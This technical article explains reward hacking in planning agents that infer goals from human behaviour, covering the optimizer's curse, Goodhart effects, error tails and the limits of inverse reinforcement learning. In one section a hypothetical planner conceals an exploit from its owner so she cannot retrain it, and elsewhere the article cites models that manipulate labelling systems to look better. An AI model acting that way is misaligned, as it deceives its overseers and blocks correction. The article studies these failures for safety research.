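# Reward hacking by planning agents that are uncertain about their goals, and cautious designs against it

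## Background: agents that plan toward goals they have inferred

In artificial intelligence, reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a system's objective but badly on what the people concerned want. A planning agent predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks one by its predicted score without first trying it, so a scoring fault that leads to reward hacking can go unnoticed until the plan is under way.

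For most tasks outside games, nobody can write the scoring rule down in full. An agent can instead infer the rule from evidence about people and keep track of how unsure it is. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell turned this idea into a research programme with three principles: the machine's sole objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out unsure what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be what people do. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from these principles. The hope is that an agent will act more carefully if its calculations allow for the possibility that it has the goal wrong. How far this is true depends on what the agent is uncertain about.

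### The planning loop

A household robot might tidy a flat for an owner who has never spelled out what she means by tidy. It collects evidence about what she wants from her instructions, her corrections, and what she does with her own things. It uses this evidence to update its goal model, which is everything it uses to judge what she wants. The goal model includes a list of candidate reward functions (rules that give each outcome or step a number), a probability for each, and assumptions about how her behaviour reveals them. The robot also has a world model, which predicts what follows from its actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as a central component of the field. A search procedure generates many possible plans, predicts their results with the world model, and scores those results with the goal model. The robot carries out the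 first action of the highest-scoring plan, observes what happened, and repeats the process.

A few terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that maximise a numerical reward, make this precise. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position of every object in the flat and of the robot's arm. An action is what the agent does in a state. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. A trajectory is the resulting path of states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

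G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy might produce.

A planning agent never sees the return of a plan before choosing it. It has a prediction, which depends on both of its models. With several candidate reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, the simplest way to score a plan is to average:

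score of plan = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ | evidence) × (predicted return of the plan under Rᵢ)

An error in the probabilities, the candidates or the predicted results carries over into a plan's score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many plans then favours those whose errors raise their scores, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the people concerned want. The proxy reward is the one the agent optimises instead. A programmer may have written the proxy by hand, or a model may have learned it from data. For an agent that averages over candidate reward functions, the weighted average is also a proxy.

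*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter. The robot could hack this reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Suppose it begins by washing the cups and shelving the books. This reduces visible clutter and benefits the owner, so the proxy and the true reward rise together. Once the real tidying is done, the robot can only raise the proxy further by doing things like pushing the owner's post under the sofa. It is then over-optimising, which means optimising the proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows the typical curve, in which the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

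An incomplete proxy isn't necessarily dangerous. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In their cleaning example, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen matter equally. A robot rewarded only for the attic would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which reverses the true order. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, although the kitchen is still missing from the reward.

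*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines how bad behaviour must be to count as hacking by comparing it with a trusted policy, a way of acting that people already accept as reasonable. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy produces, as average vehicle speed correlates with short commutes when ordinary drivers are on the road. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the trusted policy would have. The correlation requirement excludes an agent that maximises the exact opposite of the true reward, which does terrible things but which nobody would say had hacked a proxy.

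### Probabilities over goals

After seeing some evidence, an agent can give each candidate reward function a probability. The full set of these probabilities is its posterior over rewards, and Bayes' rule says how to compute it:

P(R | evidence) = P(evidence | R) × P(R) / P(evidence)

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the evidence came in, and P(evidence | R) is how likely the evidence would be if R were the true reward.

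Suppose the tidying robot considers two goals equally likely. On the first, the owner wants nothing lying about. On the second, she wants everything where she will look for it. One evening she clears the table but leaves her reading glasses out. The robot's goal model gives this a probability of 0.1 if the first goal is right and 0.6 if the second is. The second goal then has probability

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86.

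The figures 0.1 and 0.6 come from an assumption about how people act on their goals, so the answer can be no more reliable than that assumption.

Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for the agent to keep the whole distribution over goals instead of adopting the most likely one. The evidence is always limited, and even unlimited observation of someone's behaviour may fit several reward functions equally well, so a single best guess discards alternatives that the data never ruled out.

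### Three kinds of uncertainty

The robot may be unsure which goal is right and how the world works. For example, it may not know whether the vase will survive a grip on the rim, or whether the cupboard is already full. It can treat both kinds of uncertainty the same way, by listing the possibilities and giving each a probability.

The list may also not contain the true goal. The owner may care most that nobody touches her late father's desk, which neither candidate goal covers. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because a goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the robot observes. More evidence can make the problem worse. If the owner leaves her glasses out on three separate evenings, and the robot treats each as independent evidence at the same six to one, the odds for the second goal reach 216 to 1, and the robot becomes more than 99% sure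 of a goal that leaves out the desk.

Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, follows a scheme by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is the chance that remains once a person has settled on one fully specified model. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a set is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. Uncertainty among listed goals and uncertainty among listed world models are both ambiguity in this sense. More generally, a misspecification is any false assumption built into a model, including a wrong belief about how people act on their goals.

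In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) consider a decision maker who has a set of well-motivated models but fears that none is right. They propose also considering possibilities outside the set, with less weight on those further from it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies essentially the same notion of misspecification to AI systems. An agent's class of world models is misspecified if the process that governs its environment is outside that class.

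Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent that is part of the world, and so smaller than it, cannot store an exact model of it. The agent therefore cannot count on realizability, the assumption that its prior gives the true environment some probability. Without realizability, Bayesian predictions still fall behind those of any hypothesis in the prior by no more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior probability. But the posterior may oscillate forever, and its probabilities may no longer match how often things happen. Even the guarantee about prediction doesn't by itself ensure that a planner will choose well.

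Attempts to turn uncertainty into caution often use two tools. The first is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q. It is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, expressed in nats if the logarithm is natural or bits if it is base 2. If a policy always takes an action that a trusted policy takes one time in a thousand, its divergence from the trusted policy is about 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

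The second tool is an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, for instance from different random starting points. Designers use differences between the models' outputs as a rough estimate of uncertainty. The estimate is rough because models with the same data and design may also make the same mistakes.

### Which real systems fit the picture

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes a robot controller that runs most of this loop, using a learned world model and a learned reward model. At each moment, the controller tries out action sequences inside the world model, three steps long by default, and adds the predicted rewards to a learned estimate of all later reward. It executes the first action and replans. To make the controller cautious, the team subtracts a penalty that grows as the members of an ensemble disagree more about the long-run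 estimate. They use this disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty and don't claim that it is calibrated. They trained the system entirely in simulation, then used it on a real seven-jointed arm to fit a wrench around a nut. The system lacks the human part of the loop, because its reward model learned from the simulator's reward rather than from anyone's wishes.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 methods for judging robot behaviour against a task description, often from video. Some of these evaluators score candidate actions before the robot commits to one. The survey cites real-robot tests in which learned reward models scored unsafe or only superficially task-like behaviour too highly, while human evaluators rejected it. Liang and colleagues also observe that the harder a system optimises against an evaluator, the more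 faithful that evaluator needs to be.

Inferred goals are widely used, but most systems that use them don't represent uncertainty about them. Bajgar and colleagues list navigation in Google Maps and autonomous driving among the applications of rewards inferred from human behaviour, and note that systems at this scale generally learn a single reward function rather than a posterior over reward functions. Their own method learns a posterior, and they tested it on small grid worlds, a lunar-lander simulation, a highway simulation and two Atari games.

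Language-model agents fit this description more loosely. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, identifies a common pattern of propose, simulate and score. The model lists possible actions and imagines the immediate result of each, then a scoring rule selects one. In form, this is a short planning loop. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested whether the imagined results themselves help, using three open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in a text-based household game. Over 1,590 individual decisions, showing the agent the true result of each action raised its accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while its own simulations changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Over whole games, simulation did raise one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, but a note that only recalled earlier observations, without predicting anything,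 recovered two thirds of that gain. The simulations therefore seem to have worked mainly as reminders of what was already in the model's history. These results concern one-step lookahead in fairly small models and may not hold for the strongest ones.

An agent that reasons in words before acting isn't necessarily doing search either. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which picks whatever looks best at the current step, and contrasts it with methods that explicitly evaluate long-term consequences.

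Many trained policies contain no separate search procedure. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) distinguishes explicit planners, such as the game-playing program MuZero, from implicit ones, which have no separate world model or planning algorithm but still behave as if they planned. The best evidence for implicit planning comes from inside the networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports plans decoded from the internal state of an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. These plans often covered the whole solution early in the game, though many contained mistakes. The evidence for language models is patchier. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that an observer can read a strong signal about future output from a network's activations even when the network does not demonstrably use that signal.

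A policy that never searches can still hack its reward, because training has already searched for policies that score well. Skalse and colleagues count as optimisation any process that moves through candidate policies toward higher proxy reward, which includes ordinary training. Language models trained on human feedback are the main example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and the score from a model fitted to people's comparisons between responses as the reward. Training usually includes a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, since the policy might otherwise exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. Results about such models therefore bear on planning agents, but training scores responses that the model has actually produced, whereas a planner scores outcomes that exist only in its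 world model.

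## Why a search for the best plan finds errors in the goal model

The plan that scores highest in a search tends to be overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper about business decisions, such as how to develop an oil field. It also applies to a machine that searches through plans.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the tidying robot has three plans, all worth zero to the owner. It scores each plan at its true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is therefore unbiased. But the robot picks the plan with the highest score, which is negative only if all three scores are, and that happens one time in eight. On average the highest score is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The chosen plan is still worth zero, so it falls short of its score by about 0.85 on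 average. Smith and Winkler call this average shortfall the expected disappointment.

The plans need not be equal, nor the errors normal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the general case in one line. Call the plan with the highest score "top" and the plan with the highest true value "best". Then

score(top) − value(top) ≥ score(top) − value(best) ≥ score(best) − value(best)

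The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than the best one, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher score than the top one. The last difference averages zero because the scores are unbiased, so the first difference, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more.

Disappointment grows with the number of plans compared. For equally good plans, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two plans, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With a million it is still just under five, because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution.

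Looking several steps ahead adds to the problem. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a decision tree in which somebody picks the option with the higher estimated payoff at each branch. Using those same estimates to value the whole tree gives a total that is too high. If a robot makes ten such choices in a row, each between two equally good options estimated with an independent error of typical size 1, it overrates its plan by 5.6 on average. The typical error in a ten-step plan picked at random is 3.2.

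The curse weakens when the plans' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler took three plans with evenly spaced true values and varied the gap between neighbours. Their paper understated the disappointment because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures, some of which are below. Gaps and disappointment are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

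| Gap between neighbouring plans | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The bias is also weaker when options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with a score that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one score is too high, and then an overrated option is chosen. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears. Errors change the choice only when they favour some plans over others. A robot that overrates every plan by ten points because it thinks the owner cares more about tidiness than she does will still choose the right plan.

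### Disappointment and bad choices

Nothing described so far harms the owner. As the post on Gelman's blog points out, the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. An agent that only judges which of two plans looks better, without scoring either, makes no predictions that its results could fall short of. It still picks the same plan as an agent that scores them. If the curse were only about disappointment, removing the scores would cure it and change nothing for the owner.

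The objection is right as long as the errors are of the same kind for every plan. If proxy reward and true reward follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the expected true reward increases linearly with the proxy. The plan with the highest proxy reward then has the highest expected true reward, however many plans the agent considers, although it will be worth less than its score.

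The objection fails when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose an agent can choose among five good actions worth 10 each and five bad actions worth −20 each. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 2 for the good actions and 100 for the bad ones. The highest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages about 12 among the good actions and about 96 among the bad ones. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it picks a bad one roughly 90% of the time and gets about −17 on average, compared with −5 for picking at random.

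Every estimate in this example is unbiased, but the search does worse than chance because it favours whatever the agent understands least. An agent that only ranks its options would do just as badly if it used the same noisy judgements.

This can happen even when the bad actions are no worse on average. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects whose true effects all came from the same distribution. The evaluator's errors were four times as large for half of the projects, the speculative ones. A speculative project ranked first 93% of the time. Funding the best-looking of the other fifteen instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

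The overestimate that causes disappointment can also lead to a bad decision when the alternative is to do nothing. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems in which a language model proposes changes and the loop keeps those that measure as improvements. If a change makes things worse by e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so a real loss of e looks like a gain of about half that size. A robot deciding whether to tidy the flat has the same problem, because it is much less certain of the value of its best plan than of the value of leaving the flat alone.

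### From noise to flaws in the goal

So far we have assumed that the errors are random, but a goal model's errors are usually fixed. If the robot's goal model overrates hiding things, it will do so every time, and more computation won't average the error away. The search will still tend to pick overrated plans, because this happens when errors differ from plan to plan, whether they are random or fixed.

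Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's curse combines this law with the optimizer's curse. An agent that searches hard for high proxy reward tends to find plans whose proxy reward exceeds their true reward, even though the agent does not aim for that gap. A more capable agent searches more plans and finds smaller flaws in the goal model, so a model that was good enough for a weak planner may not be good enough for a strong one.

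High accuracy on past data does little to stop a search from exploiting a model's errors. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general pattern. When someone trains a model to approximate the true objective and then optimises against the model, the result exploits the model's prediction errors, even if the model fits its training data very well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case that shows why. Many statistical methods deliberately pull a model's predictions toward simple, stable answers. This can leave the model badly wrong about an option that hardly ever occurs in the data while its average error stays very low, yet an optimiser can choose that option every time.

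A reward model with a small average error can still mislead a search for the best plan. Suppose the model is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000 and rates the remaining plan 50 points too high. Its average error is only 0.05 points, but a search over all 1,000 will choose the overrated plan unless another plan is better by more than 50 points. The tidying robot learned what its owner likes from ordinary evenings, when nobody pushed the post under the sofa, so it has the least evidence about the plans that an unrestricted search adds.

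### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy: before comparing plans, shrink each score toward what one would have expected without it, and shrink uncertain scores more. If true values and errors are both normal, the corrected value of a plan is

corrected value = α × score + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

Here σ_true is the standard deviation of true values across plans, and σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors in their scores. In titotal's simulation, the true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives around a prior mean of zero. For a well-studied project with a σ_error of 50, α is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For a speculative project with a σ_error of 200, α is 0.2. After the correction, the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the winning project as to overestimate it.

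The correction lowers the top scores without changing their order if every plan has the same prior mean and the same error, but it can reverse the choice if the errors differ. The ten true values in the earlier example have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. An agent with that prior would give the estimates of the good actions an α of 0.98 and those of the bad actions an α of 0.02. The leading good action's score would barely change, at 12, while the leading bad action's score would fall from 96 to about −3, so the agent would choose a good action almost every time.

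The remedy works because the corrected value is the average true value given the scores, which the agent knows when it chooses. An unbiased score is right on average for a plan whose true value is fixed, but the agent doesn't know that true value. Since the corrected value is already conditional on the scores, choosing by them introduces no further bias. This argument is exact for any number of plans, but it assumes that the prior and the error sizes are correct.

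In the ten-action example, an agent that believed the error on the bad actions was 30 instead of 100 would give their estimates an α of 0.2. The bad action with the highest estimate would then typically have a corrected value of about 15, and the agent would choose it again. A prior that is too wide has the same effect, because α depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the agent thought true values varied by 50 around the mean instead of 15, it would also usually choose a bad action.

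These numbers are hard to get right even with good data. As titotal points out, an evaluator sees only estimates, and their spread mixes real differences with errors. Evaluators also don't usually know how far the errors are shared or how they are distributed. For such reasons, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, although it multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the main evidence comes from a single experiment.

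The same problem is harder for a planning agent, because its search can find errors in the correction as well as in the rest of the goal model. If the agent is wrongly confident about even a few kinds of plan, the correction will not shrink their scores enough, and the search will tend to choose them. The Bayesian correction therefore removes the curse only if the agent's uncertainty is accurate for every plan the search can reach. Otherwise, the agent becomes vulnerable to errors in its estimates of how reliable the scores are, instead of errors in the scores themselves.

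### How rare the large errors are

The harm from hard selection depends heavily on the largest errors. Researchers study this with a simple model in which a plan's proxy reward U is the sum of its true reward V and an error X. The agent picks at random among plans with a proxy reward of at least t, so raising t makes it more selective. Researchers then examine how the average true reward of the chosen plans changes as t rises.

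A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution has a light tail. Among normal draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. If V and X are both normal, a very high U therefore most likely comes from both being fairly high. The result changes if V is normal but the error X has a heavy tail, such as one where the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³. About half of the errors above 40 are then also above 50, so an extreme U almost always comes from an extreme X combined with an ordinary V.

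*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both cases for errors that are independent of true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed in a suitably regular way, and its tail is heavier than the true reward's by more than a linear factor, then as t grows the average true reward of the chosen plans returns to the average over all plans. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the chosen plans grows without limit.

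The difference also appears in finite searches. The table below gives the average true reward of the chosen plans when V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the middle column, the error is normal with the same standard deviation. In the right-hand column, the error is zero for 999 plans in 1,000 and 10 points for the rest.

| Minimum proxy reward t | Normal error on every plan | 10-point error on one plan in 1,000 |
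|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.00 |

The rare error has a standard deviation of 0.32, a third of the other error's. Under mild selection it does almost no harm, and the goal model looks excellent. Between t = 3 and t = 4, the chosen plans change from mostly good to almost all overrated. An error with a maximum of 10 isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so the true reward recovers under still stricter selection, reaching 0.80 at t = 10 and continuing to rise.

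In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the tail gets heavier, the correlation between the measure and the goal among high-scoring options falls to zero and then becomes negative, so that further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal.

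Harm here means a loss compared with milder selection. If errors are independent of true reward, selecting for a high proxy can't make the expected true reward lower than a random plan's. Whether a random plan is "catastrophic" depends on the agent. A robot arm that moves at random does little, but a random choice among the plans available to a very capable system might do great damage.

Independence is the weakest assumption in these results. Elaborate plans tend to have larger effects and are also harder to judge. In the tidying example, error and harm have the same cause, since the robot's goal model overrates a plan because the plan hides the owner's things. Kwa and colleagues show that light tails are no protection once independence goes. In their example V is again normal, and the error averages zero at every value of V. But only mediocre plans, with V between −1 and 1, have any error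 at all, and theirs has a standard deviation of 2. For a plan with no error to reach a score of 10, its true reward would have to be ten standard deviations above the mean. A mediocre plan needs an error of about five. Extreme scores therefore come from mediocre plans, and however strict the selection, the average true reward never exceeds 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as zero. It is in fact 1, because the top of the mediocre range has a slight advantage, but the point stands.)

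Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can reverse the usual advice about tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large discrepancies tend to occur with low values of the goal. In this case, optimising the proxy drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the scores from two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Yet earlier experiments by other researchers had found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors aren't independent of true quality, since text that earns an undeserved score may also have features that people dislike. Dependent errors seem more plausible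 than independent ones for goal models generally, so measuring the tails of a reward model's scores can't establish that hard optimisation is safe.

### Planning ahead of feedback

The usual way to deal with a faulty reward model is to keep correcting it. Developers train the agent and the reward model in parallel. When the agent finds some odd way to score well, people rate the new behaviour, the reward model learns from the ratings, and the exploit stops earning a high score. This works if the agent must try an exploit to discover it and the early attempts do little damage.

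A planning agent can use its world model to find an exploit without first trying it in the real world. If the predicted score is high, the agent can carry out the whole plan on its first attempt. People can then rate the outcome only after it has happened. If that attempt causes irreversible damage, correcting the reward model will be too late to prevent it.

A planner that is capable enough may also predict the correction. Suppose the robot's world model includes the owner coming home, finding her post under the sofa and retraining the robot. Retraining scores badly under the current goal model because the robot would then stop doing what that model scores highly. A plan that keeps the owner from finding out therefore scores higher than one that doesn't. The agent can favour such a plan without any separate wish to deceive her, as long as its world model is good enough to predict her reaction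 and its goal model doesn't penalise preventing it.

In an extreme version of the argument, an agent gains access to the reward model's weights, computes which situation would score highest, and plans how to reach it. Work on image classifiers suggests what such a situation might look like. When researchers adjust an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a dog, the result often doesn't look like a dog. Training data cover only a small part of the vast set of possible inputs.

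Kwa and colleagues tried a limited version of this search on the 7-billion-parameter reward model, using gradients to look for the strings of text with the highest scores. The best string they found scored 2.24, far from an unlimited reward, while a language model's ordinary responses averaged 0.33. But they searched only a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a stronger search might find higher scores.

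The argument is stronger when a plan does its damage quickly. A robot that replans after every action gives the owner a chance to intervene while it is still carrying her post toward the sofa. Replanning doesn't help by itself, because the robot will reach the same conclusion at each step unless something changes its goal model. And some single actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, are irreversible.

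More capable reward models might make the problem minor, but only if they generalise well across everything the planner can consider, and a stronger planner can consider more. Experience with language models gives little sign that capability alone is enough. Dharna and colleagues cite models that manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look better, and argue from case studies that the abilities of large pretrained models can make reward hacking worse. Case studies can't show how often this happens, but they show that broad knowledge of human language and behaviour doesn't prevent it.

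## How an inferred goal comes to have gaps

A search can exploit only the errors in the goal model. Some come from a lack of data and shrink as the agent observes more. Others come from the assumptions the agent uses to interpret the data, and more observation can leave them in place or make them worse.

### From behaviour to probabilities

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. The agent starts with a list of candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability, and updates those probabilities using Bayes' rule. The update requires a behavioural model, which gives the probability of each action if a particular reward function is the true one. The agent can also use other evidence in place of actions. Inverse reward design, for example, treats the reward function a programmer wrote as evidence of the one the programmer meant.

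Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common behavioural models. The optimality model assumes that people always act in the best way for their goals. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often. Causal entropy maximisation assumes that they trade some reward for keeping their behaviour varied. The formula for noisy rationality is

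P(action a in state s | R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return under R if the person takes action a and acts optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best action.

In the earlier example, the tidying robot saw the owner leave her reading glasses out. It gave this a probability of 0.1 under the clear-surfaces goal (she wants nothing lying about) and 0.6 under the easy-to-find goal (she wants everything where she will look for it). With β = 1, noisy rationality produces these figures if leaving the glasses out is worth 2.2 points less than putting them away under the clear-surfaces goal, and 0.4 points more under the easy-to-find goal. This one observation raised the probability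 of the easy-to-find goal from 50% to 86%. With β = 0.2 it would have risen to only 57%, and with β = 3 to 99.8%. So the robot's confidence depends heavily on β, which nobody can observe directly.

Reward models for language models usually rest on a similar assumption. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. Only differences in reward affect the answers, so we cannot infer the absolute level of reward from comparisons.

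### Rewards that fit the evidence equally well

Even with a correct behavioural model and unlimited data, several reward functions can fit equally well. In an earlier paper that Skalse and Abate build on, Joar Skalse and four co-authors worked out exactly which ones do under noisy rationality. Only two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same. The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so they don't affect which policy is better. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

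Suppose the owner leaves old magazines in a hall tray. Half the time a neighbour takes them to read, and half the time a cleaner recycles them. A reward function that gives 1 for reading and 0 for recycling assigns the tray an expected reward of 0.5, and so does the reverse, so the owner's use of the tray can't reveal which outcome she prefers. The ambiguity is harmless while the odds stay even, because both reward functions rank every policy the same way. But if the cleaner leaves and the neighbour takes everything, the tray's expected reward is 1 under the first function and 0 under the second.

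Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee the right optimal policies once the effects of actions change. A planning agent is likely to face this problem, since people want it to do things they haven't done themselves. If people acted optimally, the agent could resolve the ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments, but this is harder when people make mistakes.

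### The model of human error

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer from a person's behaviour without assuming noisy rationality. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. Even an observer who knows the person's policy perfectly can't determine which reward function and planner the person has, because for every reward function there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

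If the owner leaves her glasses out every night, she may want them there, she may want them put away but reliably do the opposite, or she may want nothing in particular and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior, so watching her for more nights or in other places can't show which is right.

The loss can be large. A policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy, there is a reward function compatible with the evidence under which the policy has at least half of the greatest possible regret. This is because a policy's regret under a reward function R plus its regret under the opposite function −R equals the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so at least one of the two regrets is half that gap or more.

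Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones, if complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes both planner and reward, in a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. In any explanation of the owner's behaviour, however sensible, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. A few more lines of code turn this policy into a planner that ignores its input and always returns the same policy, which then fits a reward of zero everywhere. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward gives another short explanation, with the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest ones, because it must contain so much detail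 about human bias.

Goal inference is still possible, since people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, and that an agent would need similar assumptions built in. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, so it matters how wrong it can be before the agent infers the wrong goal.

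Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives precise limits for an agent that knows the person's full policy and can choose any reward function. An agent that assumes the person is perfectly optimal tolerates no other behaviour. An agent that assumes noisy rationality still learns which policies are optimal if, in every state, the person takes the best actions more often than the others and takes every action at least occasionally. It can cope with many kinds of random error, but not with someone who usually does the wrong thing. To recover the full ranking of policies, the agent must be right about everything except β, because an error in β only changes the scale of the reward.

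A short list of candidates removes much of this tolerance. Suppose the owner wants clear surfaces but forgets her glasses on four evenings out of ten. An agent that could choose any reward function would infer a mild preference for putting them away. The tidying robot has only two candidates, which predict that she will leave the glasses out on 10% or 60% of evenings, and 40% is closer to 60%. Each evening with the glasses out multiplies the odds of the easy-to-find goal by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Each evening with them put away divides the odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. After ten evenings the odds are

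6⁴ / 2.25⁶ ≈ 10 to 1

in favour of the wrong goal, although she did what she wanted more often than not.

The 2022 paper supposed, but did not show, that nearly correct assumptions about the discount factor and the effects of actions would give a nearly correct reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the agent assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one, except in an environment where actions have no effect. The same is true of any error about how actions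 change the world.

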